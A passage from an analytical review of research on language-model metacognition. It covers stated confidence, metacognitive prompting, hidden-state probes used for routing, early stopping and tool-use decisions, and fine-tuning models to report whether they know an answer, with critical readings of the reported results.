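| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

More capable models scored higher, but how the researchers measured confidence mattered even more. GPT-4's score doubled when they replaced its stated confidence with the agreement among its samples. Its low score in the first row is therefore at least partly due to how it reports confidence, rather than a lack of information about its answers. Agreement is not a report, though, because the researchers compute it by running the model several times.

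Wang, Wu and colleagues take the stability of their scores as evidence that the scores measure metacognition separately from skill. GPT-3.5's score for stated confidence stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on tasks as different as maths, medicine and business ethics, while its AUROC varied widely. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a model's metacognition might really be better in some subjects than in others. The scores are also suspiciously stable, since some of the datasets contain only about 100 original questions and chance alone should produce larger differences.

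Liu and colleagues describe alternatives based on information theory, which measure how much a confidence rating reveals about whether an answer is right. These measures depend less on assumptions such as normality.

Chen and colleagues claim that models naturally encode metacognitive signals, citing Ma and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. The Wang paper, listed in their references as *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, does not examine hidden states. It uses only stated confidence and agreement among samples, and two of its three models are commercial ones whose hidden states the researchers could not have read. Ma and colleagues' paper is more relevant, but only two of its six measures use hidden states. The studies that train probes directly on hidden states support the claim much better.

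## Metacognitive prompting

Metacognitive prompting uses written instructions to make a model assess, check and revise its own understanding. Examining an answer before settling on it might help even a model that reports its confidence inaccurately. The method requires no access to hidden states, so anyone can try it on a commercial model. However, the instructions also change how much the model writes and how it divides up the task, so a higher score does not show that the model consulted an internal signal.

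### Five stages in one prompt

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, introduced a version with five stages, which they presented at a conference in 2024. A single prompt contains the question and all five instructions. Their example asks whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" are paraphrases of each other:

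| Stage | Instruction, in brief | Model's reply, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Clarify what both questions mean | Both ask about the most beautiful beaches |
| Judge | Make a preliminary judgment of similarity | They seem similar, but one asks about several beaches and the other about one |
| Evaluate | Assess that judgment critically, and reassess it if unsure | The difference in number is minor, so they are paraphrases |
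| Decide | Confirm the answer and explain it | Paraphrases, because both seek the same kind of information |
| State confidence | Give a percentage and explain it | 95% |

The third instruction tells the model to reassess its judgment if it is unsure. To follow it, the model needs some indication of its own uncertainty, so an internal signal could affect the answer at this point. The percentage comes after the decision and can't influence it.

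Wang and Zhao tested the prompt on Llama 2 13B, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 600 examples from each of ten language-understanding datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, classifying drug interactions and identifying unfair contract terms. They compared it with other prompts, including chain-of-thought, which adds "Let's think step by step", and plan-and-solve, which tells the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

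In relative terms, metacognitive prompting scored 4.8% to 6.4% higher than chain-of-thought prompting, depending on the model, and 2.8% to 4.1% higher than plan-and-solve. Averaged over the models and datasets, the main scores rose from 71.8 with chain-of-thought prompting to 75.1, a gain of 3.3 points. The gain was 7.0 points on unfair contract terms but only 1.4 on paraphrases, or about eight questions in 600.

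Wang and Zhao report the best result from several runs, which could favour whichever prompt they ran most often. Some of the accuracies also don't fit the stated sample size, and they don't explain why. Llama 2's 86.9% on paraphrases is impossible with 600 questions, because 521 right answers give 86.8% and 522 give 87.0%.

They attribute 68.3% of the errors specific to their prompt to overthinking, in which the model makes a simple task too complicated, and 31.7% to overcorrection, in which it strays too far from a correct first interpretation. In their example of overthinking, the model must compare "excite" in a sentence about neurons with "excited" in one about fireworks. It first judges correctly that the meanings differ, but on reflection it decides that both involve triggering a reaction and gives the wrong answer with 90% confidence. In their example of overcorrection, the model also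 starts with a correct judgment and abandons it on reflection, so the two categories overlap.

They do not report how often the model corrected a wrong first judgment, so it is unclear whether the evaluation stage did more good than harm. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Answers with more than 75% confidence were right 63% of the time and the rest 43% of the time, but 83% of the wrong answers also had more than 75% confidence. Splitting the answers at that threshold separates right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54.

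### Newer models

The models in that study are several generations old, and none was a reasoning model. Reasoning models already do much of what the prompt is meant to elicit. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes cues such as "wait" as variants of metacognitive prompting, and notes that modern systems typically produce this kind of reasoning on their own.

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, tested Wang and Zhao's prompt again on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary chat model, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. These are the percentages of right answers with chain-of-thought (CoT) and metacognitive prompting (MP):

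| Task | Llama-3, CoT | Llama-3, MP | Qwen3, CoT | Qwen3, MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 78.0 | 74.3 | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| Predicting a program's output | 25.6 | 3.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Writing short programs | 69.8 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 53.0 |
| CorrectBench | 75.0 | 74.9 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| AIME competition maths | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

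Metacognitive prompting never beat chain-of-thought prompting on Llama-3. On Qwen3, it was slightly better on four of the six tasks but 12 points worse at writing programs.

However, the Qwen3 results are a poor test of reasoning models because Elenjical and colleagues limited each reply to 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models often need many more for competition maths, which probably explains the very low AIME scores. A prompt that lengthens replies could lower accuracy just because the model runs out of tokens.

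Elenjical and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's phases of planning, monitoring and evaluation. They report that it tripled successful self-correction. Human raters who examined Qwen3's reasoning found that it recovered from 12 of 24 initial errors with this prompt, compared with 7 of 43 with the other prompts. Wang and Zhao's prompt was not among the others, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a prompt based on psychological theory corrects more errors than an ordinary request to reflect. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model made only 12 of the 43 errors and recovered from three, which is too small a sample for a reliable comparison.

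*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares each answer with a second one that the model generates after a cue to reconsider. On maths problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected a wrong answer in 50,574 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 23,500.

Reconsidering corrected about twice as many answers as it spoiled because there were about twice as many wrong first answers as right ones. The published figures imply that about 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about the same share of the right answers became wrong. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models could identify which answers to change. On crosswords, reconsidering produced 5,380 corrections and 5,004 new errors, and accuracy rose by only 0.45 points. Changing course without a cue didn't reliably help either, even when the models' uncertainty was high.

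Reasoning models may also recognise a mistake but fail to act on it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) finds that models usually classify an unhelpful thought correctly when asked to, but all of them struggled to recover when such thoughts were inserted into their own reasoning. Larger models struggled more than smaller ones to recover from short irrelevant thoughts.

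### Naming the skill a problem needs

A prompt can also ask a model which skill a problem requires, rather than whether its answer is right. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each of 7,500 training problems from MATH. It produced about 5,000 names, many too specific to reuse. One name, for a problem about a circle inside a triangle, covered both the properties of triangles and calculating a circle's radius. GPT-4 then grouped the names into 117 broader skills and relabelled the problems, placing the triangle problem under "understanding of triangles".

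To solve a new problem, the model first chooses the most relevant skill from the list. The researchers then add solved problems labeled with that skill to the prompt (eight in the main experiment), and the model writes its solution.

With this method, GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the MATH test problems, compared with 42.2% for standard chain-of-thought prompting. But examples chosen by broad topic, such as algebra or geometry, gave 50.3%, so the finer labels added only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point gain. On GSM8K, accuracy was 94.3% with skill-based examples, 93.0% with the standard examples and 92.9% with random ones. When GPT-4 wrote programs to solve 500 MATH problems, the method raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 59.3%.

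Didolkar and colleagues call the skill labels metacognitive knowledge. In Flavell's theory, as Oh and Gobet explain it, this knowledge can be about the thinker, the task or the available strategies. The labels show that GPT-4 knows about mathematical tasks and strategies, but not that it knows anything about itself. They don't indicate whether GPT-4 will solve a particular problem, so they aren't metacognitive signals.

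Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, also did better with examples chosen using GPT-4's skill labels (28.4% accuracy) than with examples chosen by topic (26.1%). We would expect this if the labels describe the problems, and a good maths teacher could probably supply similar ones. If the labels described GPT-4's own way of solving problems, they should help GPT-4 more than equally accurate labels from another source would. Didolkar and colleagues did not test this.

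### Rating difficulty before answering

Oh and Gobet translated Flavell's theory into a cycle of monitoring, generating and verifying. They wanted models to assess a problem before trying to solve it, because a model that begins with a poor approach rarely recovers. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) turned the cycle into prompts for Llama-3.1-8B.

The model first rates the problem's difficulty d from 0 to 1 without solving it. It then chooses one of 20 strategies, which Oh took from the skills GPT-4 had named for GSM8K. The rating determines how long the solution may be and how much randomness there is in choosing its tokens, which is called the temperature:

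token limit = 400 + 400 · d

temperature = 0.3 + 0.2 · d

A problem with a difficulty rating of 0.5 gets up to 600 tokens and a temperature of 0.4. The model then scores its solution from 0 to 1 on coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. If the average is at least 0.85, the process stops. Otherwise the model starts another cycle, up to a maximum of three, and the low scores are a reason to raise the difficulty rating.

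Oh tested the method on 659 GSM8K problems and compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Verification. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own solution. In Self-Verification, it writes several solutions and checks each by working backwards to the conditions in the problem.

| Method | Right answers | Average time | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-generate-verify | 75.4% | 9.6 seconds | 1.3 |
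| Self-Refine | 68.4% | 7.0 seconds | 2.0 |
| Self-Verification | 67.1% | 7.5 seconds | 1.2 |

Oh suggests that monitoring improves the first attempt, because the method did better than Self-Refine with fewer attempts. But the extra steps took more time, and the choice of strategy could explain the gain even if the difficulty rating was useless. Replacing each rating with a random number would show how much the ratings contributed.

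The experiment also didn't test a plain prompt for comparison. Elenjical and colleagues got 80.7% on GSM8K from Llama-3-8B, an older model of the same size, by simply asking for the answer. The two studies used different settings and samples, but all three of Oh's methods may do worse than a plain prompt.

Oh doubts that verbal self-monitoring is reliable, because a model may not describe its internal states accurately. He also cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which models made their answers worse by criticising them, partly by rejecting correct solutions and inventing faults. The answers improved reliably only with an external checker. Oh proposes estimating difficulty directly from the model's hidden states instead.

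A related experiment by Elenjical and colleagues supports these doubts. They had the model decide, before answering each question, whether it needed their longer prompt. Llama-3 scored 69.6% on GSM8K both when it had this choice and when it always used the longer prompt, so it apparently chose that prompt for every problem. It would have scored 80.7% by never choosing it.

### Why a prompt might help

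Suppose a model's first judgments have an accuracy of a. Revision makes a share f of the wrong judgments right and a share b of the right ones wrong. The change in accuracy is

change = (1 − a) · f − a · b

For the maths problems in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, initial accuracy (a) is 0.32. The share of wrong answers that get corrected (f) and the share of right answers that become wrong (b) are both about 0.23, so accuracy rises by about 8 points. If a were 0.8 and f and b were both 0.1, accuracy would fall by 6 points. When a is 0.8, accuracy rises only if f is more than four times b.

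Wang and Zhao's word-meaning task has only two possible answers, and their models scored about 78% on it with chain-of-thought prompting. If the first judgments were about that good, revision would raise the score only if the model changed wrong judgments at more than three times the rate of right ones, so it would need some way to tell them apart. However, the gain could also come from better first judgments, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

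A longer reply could help without any self-monitoring, because each token gives the model another pass through its layers. Wang and Zhao tested this by comparing their prompt with a majority vote over 10 chains of thought, using five worked examples for each method. Their prompt still scored 2.2% to 3.5% higher, although the 10 chains probably used more tokens. This was only a partial test, because separate chains can't build on each other's steps the way one longer chain can build on its own.

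The prompt might also work by breaking the task into better steps. Plan-and-solve prompting does this without asking the model to evaluate itself, and its average score was 1.0 point higher than that of chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 3.3 points higher for metacognitive prompting. The instruction to understand the text and make a first judgment could account for some of the remaining 2.3 points.

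A third possibility is that the model benefits from processing the question again. When it reads a pair of sentences, its hidden states for the first can't depend on the second, which comes later. Restating both lets it process the first sentence with the second already in its context. This could help it distinguish exciting neurons from exciting a crowd, even if it had no internal signal of uncertainty.

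Some evidence suggests that a prompt can make a model's words better match its internal uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report moderate, consistent gains on this measure from system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that tell a model it has good metacognition. Using more tokens or breaking the task down better would not obviously produce this effect. But the match could also improve if the prompt led the model to hedge more on questions that look hard.

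### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could separate these explanations by starting every condition from the same first judgment. An open-weight model would answer each question several times. A probe trained on other questions would use the hidden state at the end of each answer to estimate s, the chance that that answer is wrong.

They would then continue each answer in different ways, all with the same number of tokens before the final answer. In one continuation, they would tell the model to evaluate its judgment and reassess it if unsure. In the others, they would have it copy out the question, divide the task into steps, or write about the topic without checking anything. If the metacognitive instruction no longer gave higher accuracy than the others, it would have no benefit for an internal signal to explain.

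If it still helped, the next step would be to test whether revisions followed the probe:

P(revise) = sigmoid(β₀ + β₁ · s + β₂ · m + β₃ · s · m)

Here m is 1 for the metacognitive instruction and 0 for a control. A positive β₂ with β₃ near zero would mean the instruction makes the model revise its answers more often in general. A positive β₃ would mean the instruction makes revisions depend more closely on the probe's estimate. For example, the instruction might raise the revision rate from 20% to 50% for answers the probe rates as doubtful, but leave it at 10% for the others.

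The analysis would need to compare different answers to the same question, since otherwise the result could just reflect the model revising more on hard questions. It would also need to account for doubt visible in the text, such as the word "seem" in the judgment about beaches. Steering the hidden states along the probe's direction, with random vectors as a control, could then test whether the signal causes the revisions.

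No published experiment seems to combine matched token counts, a probe and a record of revisions. Wang and Zhao, Didolkar and colleagues, Elenjical and colleagues, and Oh all judged their prompts by what the models wrote. The closest evidence is Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on abstaining, in which GPT-4o's confidence, measured beforehand, predicted when it followed an instruction to decline. An instruction can therefore lead a model to act on its confidence when choosing whether to answer, but no one has yet shown this for revising an answer.

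## Using the signal without retraining the model

A developer can use a metacognitive prompt, which relies on the model to act on the signal, or read the signal from outside and have ordinary software act on it. For example, the software can send a question to a stronger model when a probe predicts failure. Neither approach changes the model's weights. Chen and colleagues describe earlier methods as relying on inherent signals without explicitly optimising them, which covers both approaches even though they require very different resources.

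### Training-free measures and fitted probes

A training-free measure, such as entropy, is a fixed formula. A probe also leaves the model unchanged, but researchers have to train the probe itself on answers labelled right or wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues built probes for a pool of five models, counting GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning settings as three models. They used 7,500 MATH problems for training and validation. Five samples per problem from each model comes to 187,500 solutions to generate and mark.

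Training-free measures avoid this expense but can cost more to use. One that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested draws K solutions from a model and computes

confidence = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the final answers. If five samples give 64, 64, 48, 60 and 72, H is 1.33 and the confidence is 0.17. Five identical answers would give 1. Nobody has to label anything, but every model must write all its solutions before the software can pick a model. On MATH this cost $77.88, almost twice as much as using the most expensive model for every problem.

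Using a training-free measure often still requires labels, both to choose between measures such as CoE-R and CoE-C and to set a threshold for acting on the score.

A probe may also stop working when the task changes. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.74 on MATH but 0.52 on GSM8K, barely better than chance. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a MATH probe scored 0.85 on MATH and 0.73 on GSM8K, where it beat a probe trained on GSM8K itself (0.63). But the GSM8K probe scored only 0.54 on MATH. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from maths to programming.

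### Routing questions between models

Routing means choosing which model answers each question. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per question and solves 70 out of 100, while an expensive model costs 10 units and solves 90. A probe on the cheap model's hidden states picks out 40 questions, which include 25 of the cheap model's 30 failures. The expensive model answers those 40 and gets 34 right, and the cheap model answers the other 60 and gets 55 right. Together they solve 89 questions for 460 units, while the expensive model alone solves 90 for 1,000.

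Choosing the 40 questions at random would also cost 460 but would give only about 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 78 right answers. The probe does better because the cheap model solves 55 of the 60 questions it keeps, and the costly model would have solved only 56 of them.

The probe can decide which questions to send to the expensive model by detecting only their difficulty, not anything specific to the cheap model. Suppose the cheap and expensive models' success rates are 95% and 97% on easy questions, 50% and 85% on hard ones, and 2% and 5% on nearly impossible ones. The expensive model should get only the hard questions, because it adds 35 percentage points there but only 2 on the easy ones and 3 on the nearly impossible ones. Model-specific information matters when the models have different strengths, such as one being better at geometry and the other at algebra.

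Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each model's chance of success, p, and normalised its average cost, c, to lie between 0 and 1. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

p − λ · c

where λ sets how much cost matters. If a cheap model has p = 0.60 and c = 0, and a costly one has p = 0.85 and c = 1, the router picks the costly model when λ is 0.2 (0.65 against 0.60) and the cheap one when λ is 0.4 (0.45 against 0.60).

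These are the results for 5,000 MATH test problems, with costs based on a commercial provider's prices. Each model's answer is the majority vote over five samples. The IRT router is an earlier method that estimates difficulty and ability from text embeddings, and the oracle uses advance knowledge of which models will succeed.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
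| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice of model | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| IRT router | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Oracle | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that routing can exceed the best model's performance while cutting costs by up to 70%. In a later version, they wrote that it can match the best model. "Match" is more accurate for the 70% saving, because at λ = 0.10 the router costs 69% less than high effort and solves only about five more problems out of 5,000. At λ = 0, the router exceeds the best model by 1.1 points but saves only 35%.

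Most of the 70% saving doesn't depend on the probes. Using medium effort for every problem cost 71% less than high effort and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Compared with medium effort, the router at λ = 0.10 cost 7% more and scored 0.7 points higher. In an earlier run at λ = 0.20, the router cost 12% less than medium effort and scored 0.3 points higher. The probes therefore gave a modest improvement over using medium effort for every problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not build a router from word frequencies, although these had predicted success on MATH fairly well.

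On other datasets, the router was less useful. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at about 35% lower cost. But there were only 30 problems, and the probe for high effort had ranked that model's successes and failures worse than chance. At another setting, the router got 83.3% right for $0.54, while medium effort alone did as well for $0.49.

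### Routing with another model's hidden states

If difficulty is enough for routing, we should be able to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *LLM Router* (2026). They trained a small network to predict which of several models would answer correctly, using the hidden states of other, open-weight models at the end of the prompt. The models being predicted can be commercial ones with private internals, as long as there is a record of their right and wrong answers.

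Of six open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B best predicted the success of all 11 models in a pool that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.91. Varshney and colleagues also report that another model's hidden states sometimes predicted an open-weight model's success better than that model's own hidden states did. A router therefore doesn't need access to the hidden states of the models it chooses between.

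Across the 11 models, their network had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best method based on the text of the question. When the router ignored cost and always picked the model most likely to succeed, it was right 76.1% of the time with hidden states and 73.5% with text. In another pool of nine models, AUROC differed more (0.88 against 0.81), but accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

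A better AUROC may not improve routing much because the choice of model matters only when some models succeed and others fail. All nine models in the pool were right on 52.5% of the questions and all were wrong on 12.8%, so routing could affect only the remaining third. The questions also came from three benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a probe can raise its AUROC by recognising a question's benchmark without learning which model to choose.

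At its best, the router closed 46% of the accuracy gap between the strongest single model and an oracle, and cost 74% less than the most expensive model. Running the extra model to read each question added less than 1% to the cost in the pool of 11. But Varshney and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same benchmarks, so these results don't show how well the router would handle unfamiliar kinds of questions.

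### Stopping a chain of thought early

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop reasoning early. The probe estimates the probability that each intermediate answer is correct, and the model stops at the first answer whose estimate exceeds a threshold. If four successive answers score 0.40, 0.70, 0.91 and 0.95, a threshold of 0.85 stops the model at the third.

They tested the rule on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the 500 MATH test problems. As a baseline, they also stopped every chain after a fixed number of intermediate answers:

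| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

With the 24% saving, the model solved only two fewer problems out of 500. At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for the fixed rule at a similar number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't fully use that information.

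A probe that detected only difficulty might achieve part of this saving. It would stop easy problems at the first answer, which is usually right, and let hard ones continue. The fixed rule can't do this because it stops easy and hard problems at the same point. A better baseline would stop when the model has given the same answer twice. This needs no hidden states or labels, and it would stop many chains in which the model is only rechecking its work.

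The threshold also depends on calibration, which was poor when Zhang and colleagues applied the MATH probe to AIME. An AIME answer scored at 0.85 could easily be wrong, and stopping would prevent the model from correcting it. Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping only on MATH, by cutting chains the model had already completed. A live system would also have to detect when the model has given an intermediate answer, and they used Gemini for this.

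### Deciding when to use a tool

A model can save time by using a search engine or calculator only when it needs one. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called MeCo for deciding this. The model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool and briefly explains why. MeCo then scores the model's hidden state at the "Yes" or "No" and can override that answer.

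Li and colleagues found the direction for the score by giving a model pairs of prompts, one asking for strong metacognition and one for weak, and taking the direction in which the differences between the hidden states varied most. Right "Yes" answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, and right "No" answers lower than wrong ones. MeCo therefore keeps a "Yes" only if its score is above one threshold and a "No" only if its score is below another. They fitted both thresholds to labelled examples, so the method needs labels even though it doesn't retrain the model.

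They compared it with the model's plain answer and with a single fitted threshold on the probability of "Yes". These are the percentages of right decisions on Metatool, a set of 1,040 requests, when the prompt contained no examples or advice:

| Model | Plain answer | Probability of "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |

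MeCo's advantage was smaller when the models had better instructions or training. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 65.0% when the prompt included advice and five examples. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,000 decisions about tools, MeCo raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 82.3% without the advice or examples. The thresholds transferred fairly well to a similar set of requests, where Llama-3-8B improved from 65% to 72%, but Li and colleagues fitted new thresholds for requests that listed specific tools.

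For retrieval (looking up documents before answering), MeCo scored 76% with Llama-3-8B and the threshold on the probability of "Yes" scored 75%, so hidden states added very little. The test was easy to pass without self-knowledge, because half the questions were about recent news and the other half about facts such as the Earth orbiting the Sun.

In both tests, whether a request counted as needing a tool depended on the request itself, not on whether a particular model could handle it unaided, so the right decision was the same for every model. The results therefore show how well MeCo recognises requests that generally need tools. Li and colleagues also did not run the tools or measure the final answers, so they give no figures for the time saved or any effect on accuracy.

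### Deciding when to ask a question

A probe can also trigger an attempt to repair the reasoning. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had a model pause during a maths problem and write several questions about its partial solution. A probe used the hidden states before and after each question to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the model received an answer to the question with the highest prediction, then rewrote its latest step. In most experiments, a second copy of the same model answered the question.

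The researchers checked the probe either every five steps or only when a separate reward model gave a step a low score. With the models' reasoning mode switched off, the second version triggered on 539 of 3,839 solutions. Without any intervention, the majority answer was wrong for 277 of these (51%). The same was true of only 21% of solutions when the researchers intervened on nearly all of them, so the selective version was fairly good at finding mistakes.

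Asking a question barely changed the success rate overall. The published figures imply that it raised the rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points on problems that had been going wrong and lowered it by the same amount on those that had been going right. The net gain over all 3,839 solutions was 0.03 points. Checking every five steps reduced the success rate by 0.39 points.

Routing avoids this problem because a stronger model answers the doubtful questions. In the worked example, 15 of the 40 questions sent to the stronger model were false alarms, but this did little harm because it could solve most of them. Asking a copy of the same model adds no new knowledge, and the interruption can make the model doubt a correct solution.

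Luo and colleagues also report large token savings with reasoning mode on. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the average fell from 2,327 tokens to 568, and accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1%. But the model asked almost no questions on GSM8K (an average of 0.0 per solution), so the saving must come from some other difference between the two set-ups, such as when generation stops. On the 500-problem MATH subset, the same model used 54% fewer tokens but scored 0.9 points lower. Another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, used 53% more tokens on that subset and improved from 91.2% to 97.0%.

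### Choosing among samples

A developer can also sample several answers to the same problem and use a signal to pick the best. A signal that detects only the problem's difficulty is no better than picking at random, even if it works well for routing, because it gives every answer the same score.

Even a signal that distinguishes between attempts needs to be strong to pick out the right one reliably. If five of six samples are wrong, the right one must outscore all five. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, and the within-problem AUROC is 0.7. The right answer then scores highest about 37% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice.

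Ma and colleagues tested their training-free measures in this way. They drew six solutions per problem and picked the one with the highest average score over its steps. They tried six measures, each with and without MIRA, the adjustment that adds the scores of later steps. The table compares the best of these 12 scores with a majority vote over answers:

| Model | GSM8K (250 problems) | MATH500 (500) | MinervaMATH (272) |
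|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best measure | 75.6% | 44.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote | 86.8% | 51.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, best measure | 80.4% | 23.2% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, majority vote | 86.8% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, best measure | 49.6% | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B, majority vote | 60.4% | 9.2% | 3.3% |

Majority voting beat the best measure in six of the nine comparisons and tied in one, even though the best measure was picked after the results were known. Ma and colleagues emphasise the exceptions on MinervaMATH, where the best measure for Qwen2.5-7B reached 12.13% against 10.66% for majority voting. That is 33 problems against 29, and a difference of four is weak evidence when the best measure was chosen from 12 scores. Still, majority voting should do worse on hard problems, because the most common answer is often wrong.

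CoE-R reached the 75.6% on GSM8K with MIRA's adjustment, and only 54.8% without it. This gain may have little to do with hidden states. The published version of MIRA makes the scores of a solution's steps add up to 1. Their average is therefore 1 divided by the number of steps, so the solution with the fewest steps always has the highest average. All six adjusted measures would then have chosen the same solutions, apart from ties. Their accuracies ranged from 57.6% to 75.6%, so the experiment probably used another formula, such as the sigmoid that fits the paper's own example. But with a sigmoid and positive scores, solutions with more steps tend to get higher averages. Ma and colleagues don't report the accuracy of choosing by the number of steps alone, which would show how much the measures contribute, or of choosing at random, which would show whether they help at all.

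Majority voting uses the same six samples and needs no hidden states or output probabilities. However, it works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers do, so it can't choose among six essays. A signal that separates good attempts from bad ones would be more valuable for essays, but Ma and colleagues tested only maths.

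## Training the model to use the signal

A router or an early-stopping rule leaves the model unchanged. The model's stated confidence is as misleading as before, and anyone who runs the model without the extra software gets no benefit. The alternative is to change the model's weights so that its answers, refusals and stated confidence follow the signal.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argued for this in their 2024 paper *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They used supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output), with answers labeled right or wrong.

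The argument for training a model to use the signal has three premises: its hidden states or output probabilities contain information about whether it will succeed, its behaviour follows that information poorly without special training, and training can connect its behaviour to that information. If all three hold, developers should optimise the connection directly instead of hoping that general training will produce it. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary training on facts treats every error as missing knowledge and every right answer as mastery, although a model can be sure of a wrong answer and unsure of a right one.

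How well the second premise holds depends on the behaviour. Ackerman compared models' choices in the Delegate Game with the confidence they stated when asked. After he controlled for surface cues, most models' choices tracked the uncertainty of their baseline answers more closely than their stated confidence did. Stated confidence therefore has more room for improvement than decisions do. But making better use of a poor signal would not help much, as GPT-4o's small gain from abstaining showed.

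### What training could change

Suppose that before this training, a probe on the model separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, while the model's stated confidence scores only 0.60. If training raises the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.75 and a new probe still scores 0.75, then training has probably just taught the model to report information it already had.

If both rise to 0.85, the extra information may have been in the hidden states all along, in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, or training may have added it. A more flexible probe on the untrained model could help to tell these possibilities apart.

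A model trained on thousands of its own answers, each marked right or wrong, can learn where it tends to fail, for example that it is bad at birth years. Another model could learn the same thing from those answers, as Xiao and colleagues' general predictor did from the records of eight models. Better confidence estimates after such training are therefore not enough to show that a model consults its own state.

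*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests the linking explanation on Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In the first, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty between the answer options when it answers the same question in a separate run. In the second, the model decides whether to answer or delegate.

The model's stated confidence tracked its uncertainty better than chance after pre-training alone. The match improved after training to follow instructions, and again after fine-tuning on the task itself. Fine-tuning on the delegation task also improved the confidence reports, even though its labels were only "answer" or "delegate".

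*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this kind of test using two different tasks, in which a model either rates its confidence in its answer to one question or chooses which of two questions it is more likely to get right. If the model uses the same latent confidence for both tasks, training on one should improve the other. Transfer from delegating to reporting fits this idea, but it would also occur if the model had learned from delegating that certain kinds of question are hard.

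The hidden states provide more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, the states from which Llama produced its confidence report contained more linearly readable information about how uncertain it had been when answering. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the reports but mostly preserved the accuracy of the answers. The information already existed when the model answered, and training seems to have made it available when the model reported. But the reports track the model's uncertainty, not whether its answer is correct, so a model that was wrongly certain Milne was born in 1892 could report its certainty perfectly and still mislead the reader.

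### Training on whether the model knows the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues train for correctness instead. They ask a model a trivia question, such as which city David Soul comes from, and in a separate run they ask whether it knows the answer. They measure type-2 sensitivity as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "Yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "Yes" when wrong)

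where Φ⁻¹ again converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The published rates imply that the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.20. After training, the shares were 58% and 23%, and d′ was 0.93.

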